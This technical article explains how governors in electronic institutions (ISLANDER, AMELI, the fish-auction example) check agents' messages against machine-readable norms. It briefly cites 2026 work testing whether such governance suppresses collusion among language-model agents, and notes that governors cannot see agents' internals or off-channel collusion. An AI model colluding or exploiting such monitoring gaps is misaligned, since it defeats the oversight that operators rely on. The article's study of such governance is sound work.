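# Governors that check agents' actions against a machine-readable institution

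## What is a governor, and what is the institution it enforces?

A governor is a program that sits between a software agent and the other participants it deals with. The agent cannot act on them directly, so it sends each intended action to its governor, which has the action checked against a machine-readable set of rules and then allows or rejects it. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed the idea in the late 1990s and called such a set of rules, together with the software that enforces it, an electronic institution.

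The first example was a fish auction in the port of Blanes, in Catalonia, where an auctioneer offers each box of fish at a high price and calls lower and lower prices until a buyer says "mine". In the software version, a program can act as the buyer and send a bid to its governor when the price suits it. If the program has the role of buyer and the round is open, the governor passes the bid on. If the round has not opened, the other participants don't see the bid, the auction does not change, and the program receives a notice that its action failed. Later systems also give the reason for the failure. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004), a paper on software for running such institutions, gives an example from a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices. A buyer's program asked for zero units at 18 euros, which broke a constraint in the rules, and the governor reported the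 failure to the program.

### Why designers cannot assume compliance

A governor is useful because the auction house did not write the buyers' programs. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, describes a multi-agent system as open when parties with competing interests develop its agents and nobody has access to an agent's internal state. Other participants can observe the messages an agent sends but not how it decides to send them. Electronic marketplaces are open in this sense. An agent there may break the rules because its programmer misread them or because its owner gains by breaking them, and other participants can find it hard to tell which.

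The market owns the governor and can test it. Traders keep their programs on their own machines, but as a condition of entry, every message must go through the governor. This arrangement, called mediation, requires less of both sides than running every program on the market's machines. In *Agent Mediated Auctions*, the thesis that introduced governors, Noriega (1997) expects neither side to want programs to run on the market's machines, because the operator would be letting foreign code near its machinery and the traders would be giving up control over their tools and knowledge.

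Mediation by governors limits how open a system can be. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, concede that they handle only a restricted kind of openness, in which independent agents are willing to conform to one explicit set of conventions. An agent that refuses a governor stays outside. Even when agents accept governors, the environment "cannot control their internals, but only filters the actions they attempt", as d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues write in *Communicating Open Systems*. A governor can block some of a dishonest buyer's actions, but it cannot make the buyer honest. Governors also cannot detect two buyers agreeing by telephone not to bid against each other, since an institution, as Arcos and colleagues describe it, excludes whatever happens outside it.

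Noriega describes the governor as a filter that works in both directions. It passes the agent's messages to the market only if they suit the agent's role and the moment, and passes messages to the agent only if they belong to the market's protocol. If the agent misses the deadline for an answer that the rules require, the governor gives a default answer and informs the agent. The governor was modelled on the electronic device that buyers at Blanes could use to signal "mine". The name came from a colleague, Carles Sierra, who had in mind the tutor who is responsible for children's behaviour. The group had also considered "shield", which seemed too static, and "pedant", which fitted fairly well but sounded unpleasant.

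### Roles, scenes and norms

The institution is the standard that a governor checks agents' actions against. The term comes from the economist Douglass North, who defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society, meaning the formal or informal constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual of parliamentary procedure, is an institution in this sense, while an assembly that follows it is an organisation. Everyday speech blurs the two, and d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they do too. A governor can use an institution only if it is an explicit set of roles, procedures and norms in a form that a program can read. The file that holds it is called the specification.

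The fish market has buyers, sellers and staff, and its rules apply to these roles rather than to particular agents, so a newcomer who registers as a buyer has the same rights and duties as every other buyer. Outside agents cannot take staff roles such as auctioneer. The day's business is divided into scenes, which are bounded group activities, each with its own protocol. Sellers deliver their fish, buyers register, the auction runs, and each side then settles its accounts. Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2000), in *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, describe the protocol of the auction scene in FM96.5, the Java program that reproduced the market. The price drops by a fixed step at fixed intervals. If nobody has bid by the time it reaches the seller's reserve price, the auctioneer withdraws the box. If several buyers bid at the same price, the round restarts at a higher price, and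 after a set number of such ties the program picks one of the bidders at random. A human auction could leave tie-breaking to loose convention, but the program needed an explicit rule. Noriega explains in *Regulating Virtual Interactions* that two programs with similar buying strategies may make the same bid over and over and deadlock the auction.

A norm permits, forbids or obliges an agent in a given role to do something under stated conditions. In an auction house, for example, a permission lets a buyer bid while a round is open, a prohibition bars a buyer with unpaid dues from leaving, and an obligation requires the winner of a box to pay for it. A governor can check whether a message is permitted as soon as it arrives. Obligations are harder to check because they stay open until the agent fulfils them, perhaps much later and in another scene. The institution therefore needs a record,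 which Esteva and colleagues call the execution state, of who takes part, where each activity stands and which obligations are pending.

### What makes a message a bid

A bid sent over a computer network is physically a string of characters, just as the word "mine" spoken in a hall is a sound. The philosopher John Searle called facts of this kind brute facts, and he used rules of the form "A counts as B in context C" to describe how they give rise to institutional facts, such as a bid having been made. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the formal design of institutions, gives the example of paper money, which people can buy things with only because a social institution gives the paper that status. Artikis illustrates the distinction with physically holding an object, which can be observed, and owning it, which exists only under rules.

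Under the fish market's rules, "mine" counts as a commitment to take a box and pay for it, provided that a registered buyer says it while the auctioneer is calling prices. The literature calls a structured message that counts as an action in this way an illocution, a term from the philosophy of language. The rules also give meaning to other behaviour. Arcos and colleagues explain that while a box is on offer, a buyer can take the bid by raising a hand, and the auction house treats any other behaviour as a silent "no".

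Such a rule makes a message count as a sale inside the institution. To exchange the actual fish and money, Noriega notes, an auction house also relies on accurate labels on the boxes, credit lines for the buyers, and contracts with sellers and banks. A governor can't supply any of these. If a box is mislabeled, the buyer can get the wrong fish even if every message in the sale is valid.

### Power and permission

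Some messages count as actions only when the right agent sends them. Institutional power is the ability of an agent in a given role to create or change institutional facts by performing a specified act. For example, an auctioneer can end the sale of a box by declaring the box withdrawn, but the same declaration from a buyer does not end the sale.

Having this power is different from having permission to use it. Suppose the norms forbid the auctioneer to close a sale and withdraw the box before the price has fallen to the reserve, and the auctioneer does it anyway. The box is now off sale, because the auctioneer had the power to declare the sale closed, but the auctioneer has also broken a norm and may have to answer for it. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) mentions a close parallel in voting, where a rule may forbid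 the chair to close a ballot before a set period has passed.

An agent can also have permission without power. Artikis specifies a protocol in which several agents share one resource and ask a chair for exclusive use of it. An agent always has permission to make a request, but it has the power to do so only while it has no earlier request pending. A second request made while the first is pending therefore has no effect and brings no penalty. A specification language with a single word for "allowed" would get both examples wrong. It would have to treat the early withdrawal as void or blameless, when it is neither. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) builds the separation into its notation. The predicate pow(a,t) means that agent a has a power concerning t, a transition from one state of the system to another, and duty(a,t) means that the agent has a duty. Both predicates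 belong to an institutional layer, separate from the operational layer that contains the transitions.

### Blocking and sanctioning

An institution can enforce its norms by blocking forbidden actions or by sanctioning them. Under blocking, which researchers call regimentation, the governor refuses to execute a forbidden action, and the execution state does not change. The auctioneer's early withdrawal would never reach the market, so an agent that had the power to withdraw but not the permission could not use that power. Under sanctioning, the action takes effect, and the institution detects the violation and attaches a consequence. The withdrawal would stand, and the auctioneer might pay a fine.

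FM96.5 used both methods. It blocked premature bids, and Noriega could argue that the bidding was fair by showing that no governed agent could bid too early, stall or pose as another. But it let through bids that exceeded the buyer's credit. The round then restarted at a higher price, and the buyer had to pay a fine or leave the auction room. The human auction at Blanes deals with the same risk by making sure of a buyer's credit before the bidding. The norm alone therefore doesn't determine which method to use, and the designer has to choose.

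### Design time and run time

People write and check the specification at design time, before any agent enters. At run time, the governors apply it to the agents' messages one at a time. In the Barcelona group's tools, a graphical editor called ISLANDER produces a file containing the specification, and AMELI, the middleware that supplies the governors, reads that file. AMELI can therefore run a fish auction or a different institution without new programming. Outsiders can also use the file to build agents that fit the rules.

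The division changes what a designer has to verify. Nobody can check every program that might later try to buy fish. But Noriega argued in the thesis that if agents act only through governors, it is enough to verify the behaviour the governors allow, which depends on an agent's role and not on who wrote the agent. The argument is strong as long as the governors apply the specification correctly and the agents have no other way to act.

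Agents need checks at run time even if their design has already been checked. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents in buildings, contrasts design documents, which someone can check for compliance once, before construction, with agents that make decisions every day and so need continuous checks on what they do.

### History

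Noriega's thesis of December 1997 set out governors and the general notion of an agent-mediated institution, using the fish market as its model. In the earlier FM96.5, each trader could reach the market only through a simpler device of this kind, which Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar call an institutor. With ISLANDER in 2002 and AMELI in 2004, the technique spread beyond auctions. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*, by Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, lists hotel and hospital management, supply chains and the simulation of human activity at archaeological sites among the technique's uses. The fish trade still used it too, in a production system called MASFIT that let remote buyers and their programs bid in live auctions in several ports at once. In 2012 d'Inverno and colleagues gave the full formal account, in a specification language based on set theory and logic. The idea returned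 in 2026 for agents that run on language models. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework for AI safety, explicitly builds on this earlier work, including ISLANDER and AMELI. A second paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tests whether such governance suppresses collusion between language-model firms in a simulated market, and *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) studies agents that delegate work to one another. These experiments address whether an institution's guarantees hold whatever goes on inside the agents, a question the older work had largely left to argument. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), the older work based its claim that they do on the architecture, with formal verification in some cases at most.

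## How is an institution written so that a program can check actions against it?

A program can only compare a bid with what somebody wrote down in advance, not judge whether the bid is sensible. The writer of an institution therefore first has to specify which actions exist, what the program records about the past, and how an accepted action changes that record.

The vocabulary of actions has to be closed. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues explain in *Modeling Agent Institutions* that an agent in an electronic institution of the Barcelona kind can only send messages, enter or leave the institution, and move between scenes. The institution represents physical acts only as messages. d'Inverno and colleagues compare this with correspondence chess, whose players have sent their moves by post, email and even homing pigeon. The game requires only some way to communicate the move. A governor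 can't check an act unless the designer has assigned a message to it.

The execution state, as Esteva and colleagues define it, records the participants, the progress of each scene, the pending obligations and the values that earlier messages gave to variables such as the price. The program needs those values to check a bid in an auction with rising bids, where 18 euros is valid after 17 but not after 19. Every accepted bid must also update them in a fixed way, or the program would check the second bid of a round as though nobody had made the first.

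### A market in ISLANDER

*An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) uses ISLANDER to specify the double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices. The designer draws the roles, the protocol of each scene and the network of scenes as graphs, types in the rest, and exports the result as an XML file.

The designer first defines the roles and the language of the messages, which the Barcelona group calls the dialogical framework. The market's four roles are trade manager, which is a staff role, and trader, buyer and seller, which are open to outside agents. No agent can be both trade manager and trader, but any agent authorized to act as a trader may also act as a buyer or a seller. Each message opens with "inform", "failure" or "request", and its content uses a fixed list of terms written in the logic programming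 language Prolog.

Traders first go to a meeting room, where they tell the trade manager which commodities they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in one commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room for it, and each trader becomes a buyer or a seller on the way in. Both rooms are scenes. Esteva and colleagues define a scene as an ordered list of components:

⟨R, CL, W, w0, Wf, (WA), (WE), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

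Arcos and colleagues' trade room fills the list in like this:

| Component | Meaning | In the trade room |
|---|---|---|
| R | roles that can take part | trade manager, buyer, seller |
| CL | language of the messages | the message language described above |
| W | states of the conversation | w0, w1, w2, w3 |
| w0 | initial state | w0 |
| Wf | final states | w2 |
| (WA) | states at which each role can enter | buyers and sellers: w0, w1; trade manager: w0 |
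| (WE) | states at which each role can leave | buyers and sellers: w0, w2; trade manager: w2 |
| Θ | arcs between states | w0→w1, w1→w1, w0→w3, w1→w3, w3→w2 |
| λ | labels on the arcs | a message pattern with any constraints, or a timeout |
| min, Max | how many agents can play each role | exactly one trade manager; any number of buyers and sellers |

The scene starts in state w0. The first offer from a seller or demand from a buyer moves it to w1, where both sides can keep sending offers and demands. A timeout, which the designer set at 5000, then moves the scene to w3. A second timeout moves the scene directly from w0 to w3, so it does not hang if nobody sends an offer or demand. In w3, the trade manager matches offers with demands. It then announces the resulting contracts, which moves the scene to w2, where it ends.

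The label for a buyer's message is `inform(?b:buyer, ?t:tradeMgr, demand(?demand))`, where a question mark precedes each variable. When a buyer sends a demand, the program binds the variables to the values in that message and keeps them, so constraints on later arcs can refer to them. In an example from Esteva and colleagues, a constraint lets buyers accept only the lowest offer once all bids and offers are in.

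Much of the regulation comes from what the graph leaves out. No arc from w3 carries a buyer's message, so a late demand matches no arc and fails. Buyers and sellers can't leave at w1, so nobody can make an offer and then leave before the matching. The designer doesn't have to write a prohibition for either case.

The matching is also missing from the graph. The last label requires the trade manager to announce the contracts to everyone, but as published it sets no condition on which contracts. A governor working from this specification would stop a buyer from announcing contracts but would pass on a wrong list from the trade manager. The market therefore relies on the code of the trade manager, its own staff agent, to get the list right. It also relies on that code to get traders out of w3, since w3 has no timeout and traders cannot leave there.

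### From one scene to the next

A second graph, the performative structure, determines how agents move between scenes. Esteva and colleagues define it as ⟨S, T, s₀, s_Ω, E, f_L, f_T, f_E, μ⟩. S is the set of scenes, and T is the set of transitions, the junctions agents pass through between scenes. The scenes s₀ and s_Ω are the entrance and the exit. E is the set of arcs, each of which joins a scene to a transition or a transition to a scene, so agents never go directly from one scene to another. The function f_L labels each arc with the roles that can follow it. These labels also define role changes, such as a trader becoming a buyer or a seller. The remaining functions give the type of each transition (f_T), the type of each arc that leads into a scene (f_E), and whether a scene can run several times at once (μ).

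At an "or" transition, an agent chooses which of the next scenes to enter. The designer of a market could use one to let traders pick between an auction and private bargaining. At an "and" transition, agents wait for one another before they go on, and they can go on into several scenes in parallel. The designer could use one to make a buyer and a seller arrive at a settlement desk together.

The arcs need types because one scene can have many executions. An agent that follows a "one" arc joins a single running execution of the target scene. A "some" arc lets it join a selection of them, an "all" arc puts it into every one, and a "new" arc starts a new execution. The double auction has one meeting room and as many trade rooms as the traders' interests require. In a run that Esteva and colleagues show, execution 34 of the trade room had finished after a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers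 took part, while a trade manager in execution 50 was still waiting for traders.

### The norm schema

Since a debt can outlast its scene, ISLANDER has a separate notation for obligations, and Esteva and colleagues write every norm in the same form:

```
done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ … ∧ done(sₘ, γₘ) ∧ e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₖ
  ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊₁, γₘ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊ₙ, γₘ₊ₙ)
  → obl₁ ∧ … ∧ oblₚ
```

Each s is a scene, each γ is a pattern for an illocution, and each e is a condition on the values in those illocutions. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If agents have sent the illocutions in the first line, the conditions are true, and nobody has sent the illocutions in the second line, then the obligations in the third line hold.

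Esteva and colleagues mention a buyer who accepts an offer and must then pay. With made-up names for the messages and for a settlement scene, that norm could read:

```
done(tradeRoom, inform(?b:buyer, ?t:tradeMgr, accept(?lot, ?price)))
  ∧ ?price > 0
  ∧ ¬done(settlement, inform(?b:buyer, ?t:tradeMgr, pay(?lot, ?price)))
  → obl(?b, pay(?lot, ?price), settlement)
```

Suppose a buyer, Ana, accepts lot 7 at 18 euros. The variables take those values throughout the norm, so Ana must now send a payment message for lot 7 and 18 euros in the settlement scene. A payment from someone else would not clear the debt, and neither would 17 or 20 euros from Ana, because the pattern as written matches only the exact price. The published trade room has no "accept" message, "pay" message or settlement scene, so the designer would have to add them first. ISLANDER checks that every element a norm refers to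 exists, and that agents can reach the scenes where they have to fulfil it.

When an obligation requires two messages, such as paying and then signing for the goods, the schema's literal meaning differs from the rules AMELI derives from it. Read literally, the schema ends the obligation as soon as the buyer has sent either message, because one of the "not" conditions is then false. AMELI's rules end it only when the buyer has sent both. The two readings agree in the payment example because that obligation requires only one message.

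### Deriving duties from events

ISLANDER represents a permission to bid as an arc in a graph and a prohibition as a missing arc. Fornara and colleagues call this way of writing conventions procedural, in contrast to declarative norms, which state directly what agents may, must or must not do and are easier to communicate and perhaps to reason about. Several declarative languages are based on events. The designer lists the events that can happen and the facts each one makes true or false, and the program uses the history of events to work out who currently has which power, permission or duty.

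The Event Calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for this purpose. Its fluents are properties that can change over time. A fluent has a value at a given time if some earlier event gave it that value and no event has ended it since. The designer therefore writes only what each event changes, and everything else stays as it was.

Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use it for NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. Adapted to the double auction, their payment rule has three clauses:

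```
initiates(accept(B, M, Lot, P), obl(B, pay(B, M, Lot, P)) = true, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(B, accept(B, M, Lot, P)) = true, T)

initiates(pay(B, M, Lot, Paid), obl(B, pay(B, M, Lot, P)) = false, T) ←
    holdsAt(obl(B, pay(B, M, Lot, P)) = true, T),  Paid ≥ P

initiates(timeout(B, Lot), obl(B, pay(B, M, Lot, P)) = false, T) ←
    holdsAt(obl(B, pay(B, M, Lot, P)) = true, T)
```

The arrow means "if", B is the buyer, M is the trade manager and T is a time. Under the first clause, a buyer who has the power to accept a lot, and does so, owes the price. A payment of at least that price ends the obligation, so 20 euros now clears a debt of 18. The third clause ends the obligation at the deadline. A further, application-specific rule penalises a buyer who still owed the money at that moment. The penalty rule can apply because in Artikis and Sergot's version a fluent still holds at the instant when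 an event ends it. Oddly, after the deadline the late buyer faces a penalty but no longer owes the price, unless the designer creates a new obligation.

*InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016) describes a language that separates events in the world from institutional events. In its example of a call for tenders, an agent that publishes a request generates the institutional event of publication only if the agent has the role of requester. This program rule expresses the "counts as" relation. Other rules specify which facts the institutional event starts or ends.

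eFLINT, which van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, present in its fourth version, is a language for laws and contracts as well as for software policies. Their running example happens to be an auction. Raising a hand triggers the act of placing a bid, and when the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. Each duty has a holder, here the bidder, and a claimant, here the auctioneer. In the example, bidders raise their hands five times over a watch, Bob does so last, and Bob then owes the minimum price plus four increments.

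### Deadlines

Kouvaras and colleagues, who use language models to draft such rules from plain descriptions, point out that without time limits nobody can establish that an agent has failed to speak, so the others might wait forever for its message. ISLANDER handles this well inside a scene, where a timeout is another arc. But its norm schema has no way to specify a deadline or what happens when one passes. To make Ana pay within an hour, the designer would have to add a timeout to the settlement scene and work out separately what happens to the debt.

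InstAL writes an obligation as a single term containing the required event, the deadline event, and the violation that occurs if the deadline comes first. Ana's debt could be written as `obl(pay(ana, lot7, 18), paymentDue(lot7), latePayment(ana, lot7))`. But InstAL represents time only as the order of events, so something outside the institution has to track the time and report when payment is due.

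eFLINT has no clocks either. In the auction example the duty to pay counts as violated once a fact called `undue-payment-delay` is true, and some other system has to set that fact. As published, the fact doesn't name a bidder. In a market with several unpaid debts, one late buyer would put every other debtor in violation too, so a designer would have to give each debt its own.

Kouvaras and colleagues use the Run-Time Event Calculus, a later version of the Event Calculus that computes the intervals during which a fact holds and can add, intersect and subtract them. A designer could define the time a buyer is late as the time the buyer owes money minus the time allowed for payment. This version is also fast enough to process streams of messages. Fornara and colleagues report that their earlier auction prototype, written in another variant called the Discrete Event Calculus, did not scale well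 with the number of agents and concepts.

A program concludes that a deadline was missed when it has no record of the required action, such as a buyer's payment. OWL, a standard language for describing concepts on the Web, does not support this inference because it treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. When Fornara and colleagues moved their specifications to OWL, they had to add the assumption that an action did not happen if the program cannot show that it did. This is reasonable if every payment passes through the institution, but risky if some go through a bank. In eFLINT, the designer can mark a type of fact as open, so that the program stops and requests the missing information when it needs a fact of that type.

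### Powers

In ISLANDER, power and permission coincide, since only actions that comply with the rules have any effect. This makes it hard to describe the auctioneer who withdraws a box early, without permission but with effect. The designer would have to add an arc that lets the early withdrawal through and a norm that obliges the auctioneer to pay for it.

In the Event Calculus, power and permission are separate fluents, and the designer can set them independently. One of Artikis and Sergot's versions of NetBill gives every merchant the power to send a price quote to any consumer. A merchant has permission only if the consumer has asked for a quote or has received fewer than ten unsolicited ones from that merchant. The eleventh unsolicited quote is therefore forbidden but valid, and the consumer can accept it. At a hundred, the merchant is suspended and loses the power as well.

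InstAL and eFLINT differ in whether an act takes effect by default. In InstAL, an institutional event without the matching power has no effect, and an event without permission produces a violation. In eFLINT, an act takes effect even if the agent had no right to perform it, and the program records a violation. To limit a power, the designer has to attach a condition to the effect. An oversight can therefore block legitimate acts in InstAL and let unauthorised ones take effect in eFLINT. If an InstAL designer forgets to grant buyers the power to bid, their bids do nothing. In the published eFLINT auction, a bidder could end the bidding unless the surrounding software blocked the attempt.

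ISLANDER is most convenient when agents change roles. A label on an arc turns a trader into a buyer, and the protocol of the next scene sets all the buyer's rights. InstAL has no roles in its syntax. A designer can record a role as an ordinary fact, but Padget and colleagues concede that changing an agent's permissions and powers whenever it takes up or drops a role is cumbersome unless the designer adds further mechanisms. In the double auction, a trader changes role each time it enters a trade room.

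### Exceptions

Suppose the market decides to let charities pay late. In a graph, the designer has to find every arc and timeout that the exception affects and add a path around it. With rules, the designer may be able to leave the old text alone and add a clause, depending on how the language combines clauses. In eFLINT, an act is permitted only if all its preconditions are true, so an added precondition can only narrow a permission. A duty is violated if any one of its violation conditions is true, so an added condition can put more buyers in violation but cannot excuse any. To exempt charities, the designer has to redefine the duty or change how the program derives the fact of undue delay, for example by adding the condition "and the buyer is not a charity".

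Conditions with "not" can make rules depend on one another in a circle. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes a bidder the auctioneer if no other bidder is. With two bidders, either could be the auctioneer, and the rule doesn't determine which. The original eFLINT interpreter picked one in a way that users could not predict. A newer implementation translates the rules for Clingo, a solver that returns every consistent outcome. If it returns more than one outcome, or none, the specification is at fault. A governor has to accept or refuse each message, so the designer needs to remove such circles before the institution opens.

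## What happens when an agent asks its governor to act?

In AMELI, a governor that receives a bid forwards it to the scene manager, a separate program that checks whether the bid is valid against its record of the auction. The governor then sends the result back to the bidder. It also keeps a list of its agent's obligations, such as unpaid purchases.

### The programs behind the governor

Esteva and colleagues built AMELI as a multi-agent system in its own right, with four kinds of infrastructure agent:

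| Infrastructure agent | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | one per running institution | starts the institution, admits agents, launches new scene executions |
| Scene manager | one per scene execution | checks messages, runs time-outs, lets agents into and out of the scene |
| Transition manager | one per transition | routes agents from one scene to the next |
| Governor | one per participating agent | carries the agent's requests and the replies, keeps its obligations |

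Outside agents can communicate only with governors, which form AMELI's public layer. The three kinds of manager form a private layer. A buyer therefore can't bypass its governor and send the scene manager a bid, or a false report that somebody else has bid. AMELI relies on separate communication software beneath both layers to deliver messages reliably and in order.

The institution manager starts first and launches scene managers for the entrance and exit scenes. Once the manager authorises an agent to join, the agent gets a governor and enters the first scene. In the formal account by d'Inverno and colleagues, a newcomer has only the guest role until it names the roles it wants and the institution checks its credentials for them.

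AMELI checks what agents do against the specification and the execution state, which Esteva and colleagues write as

Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩

Ag is the set of participating agents, and Σ is the set of scene executions. T records which agents are between scenes and where each wants to go next. Obl is the set of pending obligations, each of which specifies an agent, an illocution and the scene in which the agent must send it.

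Each scene execution in Σ is a triple ⟨ω, A, B⟩, where ω is the current state of the protocol, A lists the agents present and their roles, and B holds the values that earlier messages gave to variables. In the trade room of the double auction, just after the first demand, ω is w1. A might contain a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers, and B contains the names of the buyer and the trade manager and the content of the demand.

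AMELI spreads this record over several programs. The institution manager keeps track of who is taking part and which scenes are running. Each scene manager keeps ⟨ω, A, B⟩ for its own scene and shares it with the governors of the agents present. Each governor keeps its agent's part of Obl.

### From request to reply

An agent's message to its governor consists of a conversation identifier, an action and the action's parameters. The identifier is needed because an agent can be in several scenes at once, and its governor runs a separate conversation for each. The agent uses the action `saySceneMessage` to bid.

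The governor replies twice. The first reply concerns only the message itself, and is "agree" if the message is correct, "refuse" if it is incorrect, and "unknown" if the governor cannot understand it. The second reply, "success" or "failure", comes after the governor has checked the request against the institution. Programmers have to keep the two replies apart, because an agent that took "agree" to mean that its bid had gone in might stop bidding and lose the fish. The agent can still cancel its request in the short time between the two replies.

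In the procedure below, steps 1 to 3, 10 and 11 follow Esteva and colleagues, and steps 4 to 9 follow d'Inverno and colleagues, who describe the check in more detail.

```
on a request to send illocution m in scene execution ⟨ω, A, B⟩:

 1  if the governor cannot understand the request: reply "unknown" and stop
 2  if the request is incorrect: reply "refuse" and stop
 3  reply "agree" and forward m to the scene manager
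 4  collect the arcs that leave state ω
 5  in each arc's pattern, replace every !x with the latest value of x in B
 6  find the arcs whose pattern matches m; unless there is exactly one, fail
 7  add the new values from m to B
 8  if the arc's constraints are false: restore the old B and fail
 9  set ω to the arc's target state and carry out the arc's updates
10  send m to the addressees' governors, which pass it to their agents
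11  report "success" to the sender, or "failure" with the reason
```

Step 5 depends on the difference between two signs, which Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004) explain in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*. The question mark, as before, marks a variable that the message fills in, while an exclamation mark, as in `!price`, stands for the last stored value. A designer uses the question mark to let an agent choose a price and the exclamation mark to hold an agent to a price that somebody has already named.

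The scene manager adds the new values in step 7, before it has determined whether the message is valid, because the constraints in step 8 may refer to them. For example, it needs the amount of a new bid to test whether that bid is higher than the last one. If the test fails, it removes the new values.

Step 6 can reject actions that the designer meant to allow. Suppose small and large demands should lead to different states, and the designer draws two arcs with the same pattern but opposite constraints on the quantity. Every demand then matches the pattern on both arcs and fails, because the scene manager checks constraints only after it has selected a single arc. The designer would have to give the two kinds of demand different names.

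### A rejected demand and a sale

The rejected demand for zero units came from a buyer called BIGWire in the double auction. Since the request was intelligible and the auction was open to demands, BIGWire's governor would have answered "agree" and forwarded it. The demand matched the pattern on an arc, so it passed step 6. It failed at step 8 because it violated a constraint, presumably one that requires a quantity above zero. The scene manager left ω and B unchanged, and the governor reported the failure to BIGWire.

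The reason in the failure message helps an agent correct itself. *Where Reliability Lives* reports related evidence from SWE-agent, a language-model agent that edits code. SWE-agent performed measurably worse when researchers removed a check that rejected invalid edits with structured error messages. The experiment removed the check and the explanation together, so it cannot show how much the explanation contributed.

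Now suppose BIGWire tries again with ten units at 18 euros, and this is the first message in the room. The constraint holds, so the scene manager moves the scene from w0 to w1 and stores the demand. The pattern names the trade manager as the receiver, so the scene manager sends the demand only to the trade manager's governor, and the other traders don't learn what BIGWire is willing to pay. BIGWire receives "success", which means the demand has entered the auction, not that BIGWire has bought anything.

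The sale depends on a time-out. When a scene reaches a state with a time-out arc, the scene manager starts a countdown. If no valid message arrives before the countdown ends, the scene manager moves the scene along that arc and informs all the governors, which inform their agents. A time-out changes only ω, since no message supplies new values for B. In the trade room, the time-out moves the scene to w3, where the trade manager matches BIGWire's demand with a seller's offer and announces the contract to everyone. This announcement goes through the same check as any other message. It matches the only arc leaving w3, and the scene ends with the sale.

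In the formal account by d'Inverno and colleagues, the countdown measures the time since the last valid message, so a trader can't keep the trade room open by sending invalid demands. Each valid demand, however, leads from w1 back to w1 and restarts the countdown. A trader could therefore put off the matching indefinitely by sending a new valid demand whenever the countdown was about to end, unless the designer limited the number of demands per trader.

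### A bid in the fish auction

The trade room uses stored values very little. In an auction with falling prices, every bid depends on them, because a bidder can only accept the price that the auctioneer has just called. d'Inverno and colleagues give an example of the arc for such a bid, which looks like this in the notation used so far:

```
pattern:     commit(?x:bidder, !y:auctioneer, bid(!good, !price))
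constraint:  ?x.credit ≥ !price
update:      ?x.credit = ?x.credit − !price
```

In their example, the auctioneer, John Smith, has called 10 euros for cod. Step 5 therefore turns the pattern into `commit(?x:bidder, JohnSmith:auctioneer, bid(cod, 10))`, which leaves only the bidder open. When a buyer called John Doe bids 10 euros for the cod, the bid matches and x becomes John Doe. If his credit is at least 10 euros, the scene moves on and the update subtracts 10 euros from his credit. The auctioneer can then declare the box sold to him.

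A bid of 9 euros would fail at step 6, because no arc accepts any price but 10. A bid of 10 euros from a buyer with 8 euros of credit would match the pattern but fail at step 8. FM96.5, the earlier fish-market program, let such a bid through and fined the buyer, whereas the update and the constraint on this arc block it.

If nobody bids within a set time, a time-out moves the scene to a state in which the auctioneer can call the next price or end the auction.

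Two buyers may bid for the same box at almost the same moment. The infrastructure, not the agents, time-stamps each message, and Esteva and colleagues use these stamps to put all messages in one sequence. If the first valid bid moves the scene to a state without an arc for bids, the second bid fails. A buyer with a slow connection can therefore lose to a buyer that decided later.

Speed matters in fish auctions. In the Mediterranean auction houses that Arcos and colleagues connected to AMELI through the MASFIT system, the price falls four times a second. A buyer's main agent enters a dedicated scene, where it uses a dialogue to program a simple agent to bid for it. The main agent, which may be following several auctions at once, can thus decide what to buy before the price starts to fall.

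### The obligation to pay

A scene manager handles only one scene, so the buyer's governor keeps track of a debt that outlasts the scene. The governor splits each norm into two rules, one that creates the obligation and one that removes it. It gives them to JESS, a rule engine that carries out a rule's instructions whenever the recorded facts match the rule's conditions.

Take again the norm that obliges Ana to pay 18 euros for lot 7, and call the trade manager tm. For her governor, the norm becomes:

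```
R1:   done(tradeRoom, inform(?b:buyer, ?t:tradeMgr, accept(?lot, ?price)))
        ∧ ?price > 0
      → add the obligation ⟨?b, pay(?lot, ?price), settlement⟩
        add rule R2′, with the values of the variables filled in

R2′:  done(settlement, inform(ana:buyer, tm:tradeMgr, pay(lot7, 18)))
      → remove the obligation ⟨ana, pay(lot7, 18), settlement⟩
        remove rule R2′
```

At first, Ana's governor has only R1. When her acceptance succeeds, it becomes a fact in the rule engine and R1 applies. Ana's debt enters Obl, and her governor informs her of it and adds R2′ to its rules. R2′ contains "lot7" and "18" instead of variables because a general rule would let a payment for one lot cancel the debt for another. If Ana also buys lot 9, her governor gets a second version of R2′ for that lot.

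The facts in a governor's rule engine are only the illocutions that its own agent has sent or received. This is enough for Ana's debt, because she sent the acceptance herself. But if a norm obliged the seller to deliver once Ana had paid, the obligation would never arise, because her payment message goes to the trade manager and the seller's governor has no record of it. The designer would have to make the trade manager notify the seller.

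### Getting to the settlement scene

Ana can pay only in the settlement scene, so she first has to leave the trade room. She sends her governor the action `moveToTransition` and names the transition she wants. For this request, the governor itself first checks whether the specification has an arc for buyers from the trade room to that transition. If so, it tells the scene manager that Ana wants to leave.

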